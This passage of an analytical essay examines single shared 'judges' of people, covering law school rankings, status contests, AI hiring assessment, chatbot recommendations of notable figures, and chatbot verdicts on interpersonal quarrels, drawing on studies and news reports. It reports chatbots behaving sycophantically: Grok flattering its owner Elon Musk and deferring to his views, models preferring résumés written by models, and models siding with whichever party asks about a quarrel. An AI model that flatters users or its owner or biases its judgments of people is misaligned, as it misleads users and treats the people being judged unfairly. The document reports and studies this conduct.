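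Berkeley, which had joined the boycott, fell to 16th in 2026. Its dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, told The American Bazaar that the formula had changed but the school had not changed in any meaningful way. That is plausible, because academics still rank Berkeley joint fifth. They also rank Harvard joint second, though it is sixth overall. An applicant could reasonably prefer either order, depending on whether they care more about prestige or job prospects.

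### Whether students still follow the ranking

Frye and Ryan think law schools worry needlessly about their U.S. News rankings. They ranked schools each year from 2014 to 2023 by the test scores and grades of the students who enrolled, on the theory that the most attractive schools get the students with the most offers. If applicants follow U.S. News, a school that rises there should also rise in Frye and Ryan's ranking a year later.

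They found almost no such link. For the first seven pairs of years, the correlation between the two changes ranged from −0.12 to 0.09. They conclude that the U.S. News rankings have become irrelevant to students.

I don't think the result supports that. Suppose every applicant knows roughly where each school has stood for the past decade, goes to the best one that admits them, and ignores its move from 31st to 28th last spring. The changes would then be uncorrelated, even though the ranking determined where everyone went. Frye and Ryan's earlier work found that students' choices broadly matched the U.S. News order, except that schools with a strong religious or ideological identity did better than their rank. They also accept that a change in rank might take more than a year to have an effect.

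An older study, Sauder and Ryon Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), did find that ranks influenced both applicants' decisions and schools' admissions decisions. Students now have far more information about jobs and costs than they did then, so the influence has probably weakened. But Muller says applicants still consider the rankings, and Lat adds that law firms and judges consider them when hiring.

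### Many scales or one

The fewer separate rankings a society has, the fewer people can be near the top of one. If it has k unrelated rankings, such as for cooking, scholarship and courage, the chance that a given person is in the top tenth of at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>k</sup>. That is 10% with one ranking, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

Real scales are correlated, since money, health and education help people do well at many things. The table shows how the chance changes if the scales follow a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation.

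| Correlation between scales | One scale | Five scales | Ten scales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 29% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17% | 21% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A dominant scale can produce these correlations even if people's talents are unrelated. Suppose ten communities each judge people partly by their own scale and partly by one that all ten share. If they weight the two equally, any two communities' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5. If the shared scale has three times the weight, the correlation rises to 0.9, and only 21% of people are in the top tenth in at least one community, compared with 65% if each community used only its own scale. Walzer's separate spheres are one way to describe what a society needs to prevent this.

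If ten scales each rank the same 1,000 people, each scale has 100 places in its top tenth, making 1,000 top places in total, however closely the scales agree. About 650 people hold at least one of these places if the scales are unrelated, but only 100 people do if the scales are identical, with ten places each.

The places may not all be worth the same. Coming top among local beekeepers may mean less to most people than coming top on a scale the whole country recognises, and dividing esteem among more scales could make each less valuable. But in daily life people deal mostly with a few dozen others, and if those others respect beekeeping, national opinion may not matter very much.

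### What it costs to compete

Status competition is effort to rank above others, where one person can rise only if another falls. If every law school spends another million dollars on scholarships for high scorers, their ranking may stay the same.

Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests gives a sense of how much people would spend. Suppose ten equal schools compete for prestige worth $10 million, and each school's share of the prestige equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each school spends $900,000 to get prestige worth $1 million, so together they spend $9 million. If the same schools instead compete in five separate pairs, each pair for prestige worth $2 million, each school spends $500,000, because it has less reason to outspend its rivals when there are fewer of them. Total spending falls to $5 million, and each school still gets prestige worth $1 million.

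Spending in the contest often does some good, though the model counts it all as waste. A merit scholarship pays a student's tuition, and better teaching that helps more students pass the bar exam is good for them even if every school does it and no school's rank changes. So a single contest can be useful if its measure is hard to raise without doing something worthwhile. The new U.S. News formula is probably better in this respect than the old one.

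A school can also compete by misreporting. *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings* (Farrington, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 online students at the University of Southern California's education school say inflated U.S. News rankings drove up what they paid. These are still allegations, and the trial is due to start on 8 December 2026.

### A shared signal in a music market

There is only one American market for legal education, so it is hard to tell from law schools alone how much of a gap in standing between schools comes from the ranking and how much from real differences in quality. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running several markets at once.

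Researchers built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and from people's influence on one another.

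Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. In a second version of the experiment, the site ranked the songs by downloads, which made the signal more prominent, and inequality rose further.

The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs (those that did well with independent listeners) rarely flopped and the worst rarely succeeded, but any other result was possible. Watts wrote in the *New York Times* in 2007 that "Lockdown", by 52metro, came 26th among independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another. He added that a song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five.

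Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After many listeners, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Half the time, one song ends up with at least three times as many downloads as the other. If 1,000 listeners chose independently, a gap that large would practically never occur.

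People in the experiment copied less than this because they could hear the songs. A verdict on a person or a law school is often harder to check, so people probably rely more on the shared signal in those cases.

A song that is unlucky in one of the eight worlds can do well in another. With a single chart, it has no second chance, and nobody can see which songs would have won if the first few listeners had been different. A single judge of people has the same problem if it draws on earlier public opinion, but not if it assesses each person from scratch, however many people consult it. The U.S. News reputation survey draws on earlier opinion, and the chatbots that people ask for lists of great figures may do so too.

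### How people present themselves to an AI

Law schools could read the formula that U.S. News used, but an applicant assessed by an AI usually has to guess what it rewards, and people's guesses are similar. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI is assessing them.

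In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Half learned that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half learned that a person would. Those who expected the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20, compared with 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that their assessor cared most about analytical traits.

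In another study, with real consequences, 1,789 people tried to get into a pool of paid research participants by ranking eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least descriptive. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person to.

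The researchers also tried to hire an event planner on Upwork, a site for freelancers, through two adverts that differed only in who would assess the applications. The 278 applicants showed a weaker form of the same tendency, but the researchers couldn't fully control who saw which advert.

People also adjust for human assessors. In one study, people whom nobody was assessing scored 5.42 for analytical approach, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. If 5.42 is closest to the truth, the score of the group expecting an AI was more than twice as far off as that of the group expecting a human.

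Goergen and colleagues then asked what would happen if an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6. They report that 27% of participants would be selected if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. I would treat this number with caution because the same person gives somewhat different answers on different days, so some of them would have scored above 6 in only one session even with the same assessor.

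The shift was larger among younger people, and there were weaker signs that it was larger among people who fear a bad evaluation. These differences matter because an employer who ranks applicants would choose the same people if everyone shifted equally. With uneven shifts, the employer could select partly for how hard people try to get a good evaluation from a machine.

The belief behind the shift may be wrong, since today's models can respond to emotion as well as logic. When the researchers asked participants to write why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed, and those participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human evaluator. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision reduced the original effect but didn't remove it.

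So a common judge could make people more alike without rewarding them for it. Applicants have no single idea of what to emphasise when ten employers each have their own interviewer, but they may all present the same personality if all ten use an AI. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025) warns of this "potentially more homogeneous" self-presentation. Laws that require employers to disclose AI assessment, such as the EU's AI Act, might increase the effect unless employers also explain what the AI is looking for. Explaining this would correct applicants' mistaken belief about it, but would also tell them what to fake.

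### Models that prefer résumés written by models

Applicants can do more than guess what employers' models favor, because they can use the same models. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang had language models compare human-written résumés with model-written versions, controlling for quality. Models generally preferred their own version to the human one, and often to other models' versions as well.

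The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. Simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half.

The advantage depends on knowing which model an employer uses. If employers used many different models, an applicant would have to guess which one would read their résumé. With a common judge, applicants know which model it will be, so everyone has the same reason to let it write their résumé. Once everyone does, nobody has an advantage, but anyone who went back to writing their own would be at a disadvantage. Employers also lose whatever they learned from the way applicants write.

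Applicants who use chatbots to write their résumés are in a competition much like the one for status among law schools, except that taking part costs very little. The low cost makes it less wasteful and somewhat fairer, since poorer applicants who can't afford a professional résumé writer can use a chatbot. It also means that little stops everyone from doing it.

### Gaming one test or improving on all of them

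Economists and computer scientists distinguish genuine improvement from such gaming, which raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2020), Kleinberg and Raghavan model people who choose between the two, and ask when an evaluator can get them to improve. They prove that if any reasonable scoring method can do this, a weighted sum of the measured features can too. A simple, public formula is therefore enough if it has the right features and weights, but for some kinds of effort no such features and weights exist.

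Hedden and Raghavan use the model to consider whether monoculture encourages gaming. Gaming a test raises the score on that test a lot but no other score, while getting better at the job raises every score a little. When all employers use the same test, gaming therefore improves an applicant's chances more. In the table's example, an applicant starts with a 10% chance of passing any test. Improvement adds two percentage points on every test, and gaming adds ten on just one. Each row gives the chance of at least one offer from ten employers.

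| | No effort | Improve | Game one test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared test | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Ten separate tests | 65% | 72% | 69% |
| One shared average of ten tests | 10% | 12% | 11% |

(The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the number of jobs differs. What matters is which choice is best within each row.)

The applicant should game the shared test but improve if there are ten separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate tests don't guarantee improvement, since an applicant may do better by picking one firm and gaming its algorithm. In the example, if gaming added 20 points instead of ten, it would give the applicant a 73% chance under separate tests, slightly better than the 72% from improving. Their solution, shown in the last row, is a monoculture that combines many tests into one, so that gaming any one of them has little effect on the total.

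Averaging the scores of several language models may not help, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. If they all give higher scores to the same polished style, an applicant who adopts it raises every score at once. U.S. News has always combined many measures, and schools gamed the rankings by working on several of them separately.

If employers use a language model that the public can also use, applicants can find out what it rewards, even though it too has no published formula. They can show it a draft, ask for a score, change a sentence and try again as often as they like, which nobody could do with a human recruiter.

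### Chances to try again

Monoculture might also give people too little control over their prospects. An applicant rejected by one firm can normally improve their application or practise for interviews before applying to the next. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this would be impossible under a very strict monoculture, such as one where a central platform scored each person once and sent the score to every firm.

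They again reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications. They also doubt that more control is always good, because the people who can put the most time and money into improving their prospects tend to be better off already.

Hedden and Raghavan use the example of college admissions. American applicants can take the SAT or the ACT. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT and the other half only the ACT. A student with time to study for only one test can apply to half the colleges, while a determined or wealthy student can study for both and apply everywhere. If every college then accepts either test, the first student can choose the test that suits them and apply wherever they want. The second loses the advantage of the extra work and now competes with everybody for every place. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture shifts the rewards for effort from some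 people to others, and that whether this is good depends on the setting.

That seems right for admissions, but in the example there are still two tests, and every college accepts either one. If the SAT were the only test, a student who was much better at the ACT would lose their best chance. Letting people choose how a shared judge assesses them can widen their options, but removing the alternatives narrows them.

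The replies also depend on people knowing what to change. A law school that falls in the rankings can look up which of its numbers dropped, and more than 60 schools were able to organise a boycott that changed the formula. A student can get their test score and resit the test. A person marked down by a model for seeming evasive may not know that it assessed them at all, so they have no way to improve or to game the verdict.

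## Chatbots asked who is great or important

Chatbots also judge people who haven't applied for anything. Anyone can ask one to name the greatest composer, the leading expert on superconductors or the best estate agent in Warsaw, and the answer affects who gets attention and esteem. The answer can favour the wrong people because the company that runs the chatbot may have deliberately biased it towards someone, or because the model may keep returning the same famous names without anyone intending it. Asking a rival company's chatbot is a good way to check for deliberate bias, but a poor way to check for unintended favouring of famous names.

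### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. People can ask it questions in public posts on X, Musk's social network. On 19 November 2025, a user asked whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was fitter. Grok called James the better athlete but ranked Musk ahead in "holistic fitness" because he works 80 to 100 hours a week, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*. It also rated Musk as arguably smarter than Albert Einstein and suggested that he might beat Mike Tyson in a fight by using gadgets. When someone asked it to name the greatest person in modern history, Grok answered "Elon Musk".

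Musk wrote on 20 November that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning that people had worded their questions to trick it. This may explain some of the later answers, such as Grok rating Musk a better communist than Stalin, because users had begun competing to get the silliest praise. But it doesn't explain the answer about the greatest person, because that question didn't mention Musk (MobileSyrup, 2025).

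The timing also counts against Musk's explanation. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that the flattery began within days of an update to Grok, and that xAI didn't explain why the posts were disappearing. Grok also told *Washington Post* journalists that Musk was the world's top human, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human*. Even after Musk's post, Grok ranked him among the ten greatest minds in history.

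None of this shows that Musk ordered the praise. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found the praise only in the version of Grok on X. The private chatbot said that James had a "significantly better physique". The cause may therefore have been something specific to X, such as Grok's instructions there or the posts it could read.

Grok had already deferred to its owner without being instructed to. In July 2025, xAI explained why a new version, Grok 4, had been looking up Musk's opinions. According to the explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when a user asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

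xAI responded by changing Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the new text, which told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The company added that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. An instruction like this stops a model from repeating Musk's views, but it doesn't stop the model from admiring him.

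### The instruction of February 2025

Grok's system prompt did once protect Musk's reputation directly. In February 2025, users found a line in it telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI lets the public read Grok's system prompts.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said the system was working as it should and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open.

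Open prompts worked well here, because without them users could only have guessed why Grok left out certain sources. But if Babuschkin's account is right, a single employee changed what Grok told everyone about two of the most powerful people in the world. So anyone who can edit a judge's instructions can control it, not only its owner.

### What control over a judge gives its owner

Whoever controls a common judge can raise or lower a person's standing with everyone who asks about them. A newspaper owner can order a flattering profile too, but every reader gets the same article, critics can quote it, and people generally know who owns the paper. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, usually in private, and the user often knows little about the person in question.

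Besides editing the system prompt, a developer can control a model's answers by changing its training or the sources it searches, and neither change has to appear in a prompt that the public can read. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes X users asking Grok to referee their arguments, so a bias towards Musk's opinions could also affect who appears to win a public argument.

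An owner does not fully control a chatbot's judgments. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok was telling users that Musk was not a good person, and that its reasons included misinformation and labour practices at his companies. A model trained on a large amount of public text also learns criticism of its owner, and it may be difficult to remove all of it without making the model obviously evasive.

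The flattery in November was easy to notice because LeBron James is obviously fitter than Musk. Gizmodo also describes a subtler case, in which a user asked Grok about the theory that population decline caused the fall of the Roman Empire. In the user's screenshots, Grok agreed with the theory when the user attributed it to Musk and disagreed when the user attributed it to Bill Gates. Historians disagree about the theory, so either answer would have looked reasonable on its own. Two screenshots are weak evidence, since chatbots can give different answers to the same question, but anyone could repeat the test many times.

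Testers have to ask a question many times to detect a small bias. Suppose a fair model would favour each of two business rivals half the time, and its owner shifts it to favour one of them 55% of the time. A tester would need about 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. If ten million people asked the question, about half a million of them would get a different answer because of the shift.

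The tester would also have to know that 50% was the fair figure, and for most pairs of people, nobody knows what the fair figure is. The best available check is to ask other companies' models. Those models have biases too, but OpenAI and Google have no obvious reason to flatter Musk, so a model that rates him far higher than theirs do would stand out. If everyone relied on Grok, this check would disappear.

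### Why models return the same famous names

Chatbots can favour certain historical figures even when no AI company has a stake in their reputations. Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) describes a study in which the legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry asked ChatGPT about important figures of the nineteenth century. The answers included Abraham Lincoln, Charles Darwin and Queen Victoria. These are plausible choices, but the lists were often predictable, repetitive and centred on the English-speaking world. Asked about the best television series, ChatGPT mostly named British and American hits.

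This happens because a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it in English. If writers who list important people of the Victorian era mention Lincoln more often than the Bengali reformer Ishwar Chandra Vidyasagar, the model gives Lincoln a higher probability. That probability reflects how often people write about him, which is only loosely related to how much he mattered.

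A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favors the most likely words, and a low temperature can exaggerate the difference. (The model raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 100%.) Suppose a model learns from its training text to give three names probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, it names them at those rates. At 0.5, the rates become 78%, 20% and 2%, so it rarely names the least famous person.

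Shur-Ofry also expects the concentration to increase over time, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote.

Goethals and Rhue (2024), in *One world, one opinion?*, measured the same tendency on a larger scale. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 questions such as "Who is the greatest poet?" The questions covered 15 kinds of people, from chemists to political leaders, and used five adjectives and ten languages. They asked each model every version of the question five times, which gave 11,250 answers with an average of almost six names each.

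For every kind of person, at least one name appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the answers about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists. Isaac Newton was the mathematician named most often in all ten languages.

Some of this agreement is desirable. Turing's importance doesn't depend on the reader's language, and the models agreed more about scientists than about artists and politicians. The answers also named 2,412 different people in total, but most appeared rarely, so someone who asked only once would be unlikely to see any particular one of them.

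### Which scholars the models recommend

Questions about scholars test the models better than questions about great Victorians, because databases list the scholars a model could have named. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models to recommend physicists. They requested the top five or top 100, people in a certain field, decade or career stage, or people similar to a given scientist. They asked most of the models these questions twice a day for a month, and compared the names with the American Physical Society's records of authors since 1893.

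Depending on the model, 63% to 93% of the names matched a physicist in the records. The researchers divided all the physicists into four bands by how often others had cited them: the bottom half, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. The researchers' scores imply that 56% to 69% of the names on an average list would have to come from a different band for the list to reflect the profession. For gender, the range was 30% to 46%.

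A list of the most influential physicists should consist mainly of highly cited people, so it isn't always a fault if the list doesn't reflect the profession as a whole. It's more worrying when a user asks for someone less established and doesn't get them. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) put 928,800 queries about scholars in six fields to 43 models. Some queries asked for junior professors, defined as those who had published for ten years or less, and others asked for senior professors, defined as those who had published for at least 20. The models' choices matched the requested career stage about 33 percentage points less often for junior professors than for senior ones.

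A student looking for a young supervisor could therefore get a list of people who are already well known. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of six models, also found that the models consistently favoured senior physicists. The newest models in these audits date from 2025, so current ones may follow such requests better.

In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) tested newer models on people whose living depends more directly on recommendations. On 24 July 2026, he asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in several European countries. About 26% of the 2,400 answers named a person. Grok named someone in 38% of its answers and Gemini in 9%.

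Żatuchin had also compiled a list of 939 such professionals from LinkedIn, and the models named 26 of them. Nearly all the people the models named were missing from his list, so the low count doesn't show that they recommend only a tiny elite. Answers that named someone were slightly more likely to cite that person's own website. If having a website makes a recommendation more likely, every agent has a reason to build one, and much of that effort could become status competition.

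### Whether being named brings more attention

People whom chatbots recommend may get more readers, invitations and clients. Others then write more about them, so their names appear more often in later models' training data and web search results. This loop could turn a small early lead in fame into a large and lasting one.

Even without the loop, a shared list can greatly concentrate attention. Suppose 100 scholars are equally good, and every chatbot names the same ten. If a fifth of readers choose evenly from those ten and the rest choose evenly from all 100, each of the ten gets 2.8% of the readers and each of the others gets 0.8%, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. If half of readers used the list, the ratio would be 11 to 1.

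The audits recorded whom the models name, which is only the start of the loop. Barolo and colleagues write that models reinforce a "rich-get-richer" effect, but they did not measure what happens to people after a model names them. The rest of the loop is plausible, since listeners in the music market experiment turned small early leads into hits. But those listeners could see download counts next to every song, while a reader who gets a scholar's name from a chatbot may never look at the scholar's work.

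Researchers could test the next step by following pairs of scholars who have similar records, where a popular model names only one of the two. They would have a better test if an update dropped some names from a model's usual answers, because the scholars themselves wouldn't have changed.

Models may also strengthen the loop by treating fame as evidence of quality. Researchers now use chatbots to find papers, and *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) questions whether models judge a paper by its content rather than by its authors' citation counts and universities.

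### Shur-Ofry's remedy: multiplicity

Shur-Ofry proposes that AI regulation adopt a principle she calls multiplicity. Under this principle, AI systems should show users that several answers exist, or at least tell them so. One way is to let users easily raise a model's temperature, which makes its answers more varied. She also wants a range of competing AI systems, so that people can get a second opinion.

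In the example with three names, raising the temperature to 2 would increase the least famous person's chances from 10% to 19%. But it barely helps someone the training text hardly mentions, and it makes wrong names more likely as well as right ones. In experiments on scholar recommendations, this remedy and some alternatives had mixed results. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested the first three in the table, and Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues compared different models.

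| Remedy | Effect on who gets named | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher temperature | Different names, but a similar mix of people | More unusable answers |
| Asking for a balanced list | More variety in gender and ethnicity | More refusals, and fewer names that match real physicists |
| Web search (Gemini only) | Slightly less variety | Usually fewer usable answers |
| A different model | A similar mix of people | Models differ in reliability |

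Raising the temperature changed which names appeared but didn't make the lists more representative of physicists as a whole. It may still help individuals, as Creel's randomised screening would help job applicants, but it does much less to address Shur-Ofry's concern about whole cultures disappearing from the answers.

The choice of model also made little difference, explaining only 2% to 7% of the variation in measures such as the lists' ethnic and geographical diversity. A user who asks a second chatbot may get new names, but they will probably still be those of highly cited scholars.

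Competing systems are much more useful against an owner's bias than against a bias they all share. Grok's admiration for Musk was so specific that another chatbot would probably have contradicted it. But the preference for famous people comes from text that every company trains its models on, so switching chatbots doesn't remove it.

Telling users that other answers exist takes little effort, but doesn't tell them what those answers are. Shur-Ofry also wants people to learn to ask follow-up questions. This seems more promising, because asking for a balanced list was the one change that clearly broadened the recommendations. But the user has to realise that something is missing, and then check the extra names, since more of them may be wrong.

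### Encyclopedias and newspapers also concentrate attention

Attention was unevenly distributed before chatbots. Older tools for finding experts rank people by measures such as citations, and Espín-Noboa and Méndez acknowledge that these also under-represent young researchers and those from poorer countries. Goethals and Rhue cite research that found a similar "superstar effect" in sales through earlier technologies. A newspaper's coverage can reflect whom its owner likes or dislikes, and an encyclopedia's editors decide who deserves an article.

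A fair assessment would compare chatbots with the sources people would otherwise consult. The scholar audits compare them with everyone in the field, a group that almost any guide to leading figures would fail to represent. A chatbot has an advantage over a printed encyclopedia, because a reader can ask it for a new list that leaves out people from Britain and America.

Chatbots could have the new effect of replacing many separate sets of famous people, such as those in French schoolbooks and Bengali newspapers, with the same few names. In *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, Shur-Ofry (2025) argues that the rules societies make for AI will affect how they remember their past. If everyone gets their idea of the past from similar models, people who matter greatly to one country could lose their prominence even there.

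Goethals and Rhue's results suggest that such differences have shrunk but not vanished. Gandhi was the political figure named most often in most languages, but Mao Zedong came first in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Languages with similar vocabularies also tended to produce many of the same names.

A model could preserve more of these differences by considering where its user lives. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that stating a location changed the mix of recommended scholars far more than changing the language of the question did. But the models were much more accurate for some places than others. Among the real scholars they recommended, the share who worked in the requested country was about 30 percentage points lower when the prompt placed the user in Ecuador than when it placed the user in Germany.

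## Quarrels brought to a chatbot

People also ask chatbots about someone they know well, often in the middle of an argument. Undergraduates told Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, that many of their peers used AI for relationship advice and to write break-up texts, according to WYSU's *AI's a suck up* (2026). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

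When someone asks a chatbot who was wrong in a quarrel, its judgment of both people is based on one person's account. In tests, models' answers often clear the person asking, and then clear the other person when the story is told from their side. The same model can therefore convince both people that they deserve an apology.

### Why people might defer to a chatbot

The best-known evidence that people respect chatbots' moral advice is a study by Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and her colleagues. They had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas, some of it from GPT-4o, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, and some from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. GPT-4o scored higher for morality, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and correctness, but not significantly higher for nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o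 outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. *Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, quotes the researchers' own summary, which calls GPT-4o's advice only "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct".

An earlier study of GPT-4 used 20 of Appiah's published answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that the raters, who were university students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online, found no significant difference in value between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's.

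The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it was wrong to assume casual online raters are more reliable than Appiah, since someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long and earnest thought. The raters may also have been responding to how the answers were written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of a similar study, which compared ChatGPT's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates.

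These are good objections to the claim that GPT-4o gives better advice than Appiah. They are weaker against the claim that people will defer to it, because people defer to advice that seems good to them. A more basic limitation is that Appiah, GPT-4o and the raters all had only the letter-writer's account, so nobody in the study could tell whether the advice was fair to the other person.

### The spread of opinion behind one verdict

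Some theorists expect AI advisers to be more consistent and impartial than human ones. That would be an advantage, given how inconsistent human judges are. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes this hope and its critics.

Researchers test how chatbots judge quarrels using posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Voters often disagree. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites a collection of 625,000 votes on 32,000 such dilemmas, which showed that many have no definitive answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives each of 22,451 dilemmas a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.

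A single verdict doesn't show the person asking how divided people are. Suppose 60% of people would blame her. If she asks three friends who judge independently, there is a 72% chance that they won't all agree, and from their disagreement she can see that the case is close. A model that always returned the majority's verdict would blame her every time, just as it would if everyone thought she was wrong.

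Hubbard and colleagues found that chatbots can be too decisive to acknowledge that reasonable people would disagree. In April 2025 they gave four models dilemmas such as whether a company should spend its money on factory safety or on cutting pollution. The models rated these choices as difficult, as people do, but were more certain than people about which option to take.

### Whether the verdict depends on who asks

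Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts whose writers had been judged to be in the wrong by a majority on the forum. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of the posts. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery of them.

That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a coin toss would also clear half of the authors. The comparison with humans, who cleared none of them, is also partly a result of how the researchers chose the posts. They used the verdict in the top comment, so some of the other commenters may well have sided with the author. (They report that the result holds up when they use paid online raters instead.)

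A better test is to present the same quarrel separately from each person's side. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. For each version, the models had to answer either that the writer was in the wrong or that the writer wasn't. On average, they cleared both people in 48% of the quarrels, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were decided by a coin toss.

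This test also avoids a problem with *ELEPHANT*'s other measures, which, for example, count a reply as sycophantic if it validates the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026) objects that those measures penalise warmth. A kind reply can still tell someone that they behaved badly.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the two-sided test on newer models in spring 2026, using 1,000 of the quarrels. They tested each chatbot through its ordinary website and through its API, the connection developers use to build a model into their own products. Most researchers test models through the API, but most of the public uses the website or app.

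| Model | Cleared both people, website | Cleared both people, API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Through the API, the three American models did much better than the 48% average for the older models. On their websites, which matter more for people's quarrels, ChatGPT and Claude had improved much less. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may give their public chatbots extra instructions to be warm, though the study can't identify the cause. DeepSeek, from China, was far more consistent on its website than through the API.

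The chatbots are fairly consistent when given the same story again. Klem and Peters submitted every story three times on each website, and in 91% of cases the chatbot cleared both people either all three times or never. The chatbots agree less with one another. ChatGPT cleared both people in 45% of quarrels and Gemini in 21%, so ChatGPT must have cleared both while Gemini blamed somebody in at least 24% of quarrels. The same subtraction shows that ChatGPT's website and its API treated at least 24% of quarrels differently, although both offered the same model.

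Which chatbot a person uses, or even how they access it, can determine whether they hear any criticism. These rates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model on 5 May 2026, while the researchers were still collecting answers.

Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations with Claude, using an automatic classifier that looked for things like a willingness to push back. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2026). These rates can't be compared directly with the 38% in the table, because a single conversation doesn't show what Claude would have told the other person.

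### The effect on making amends

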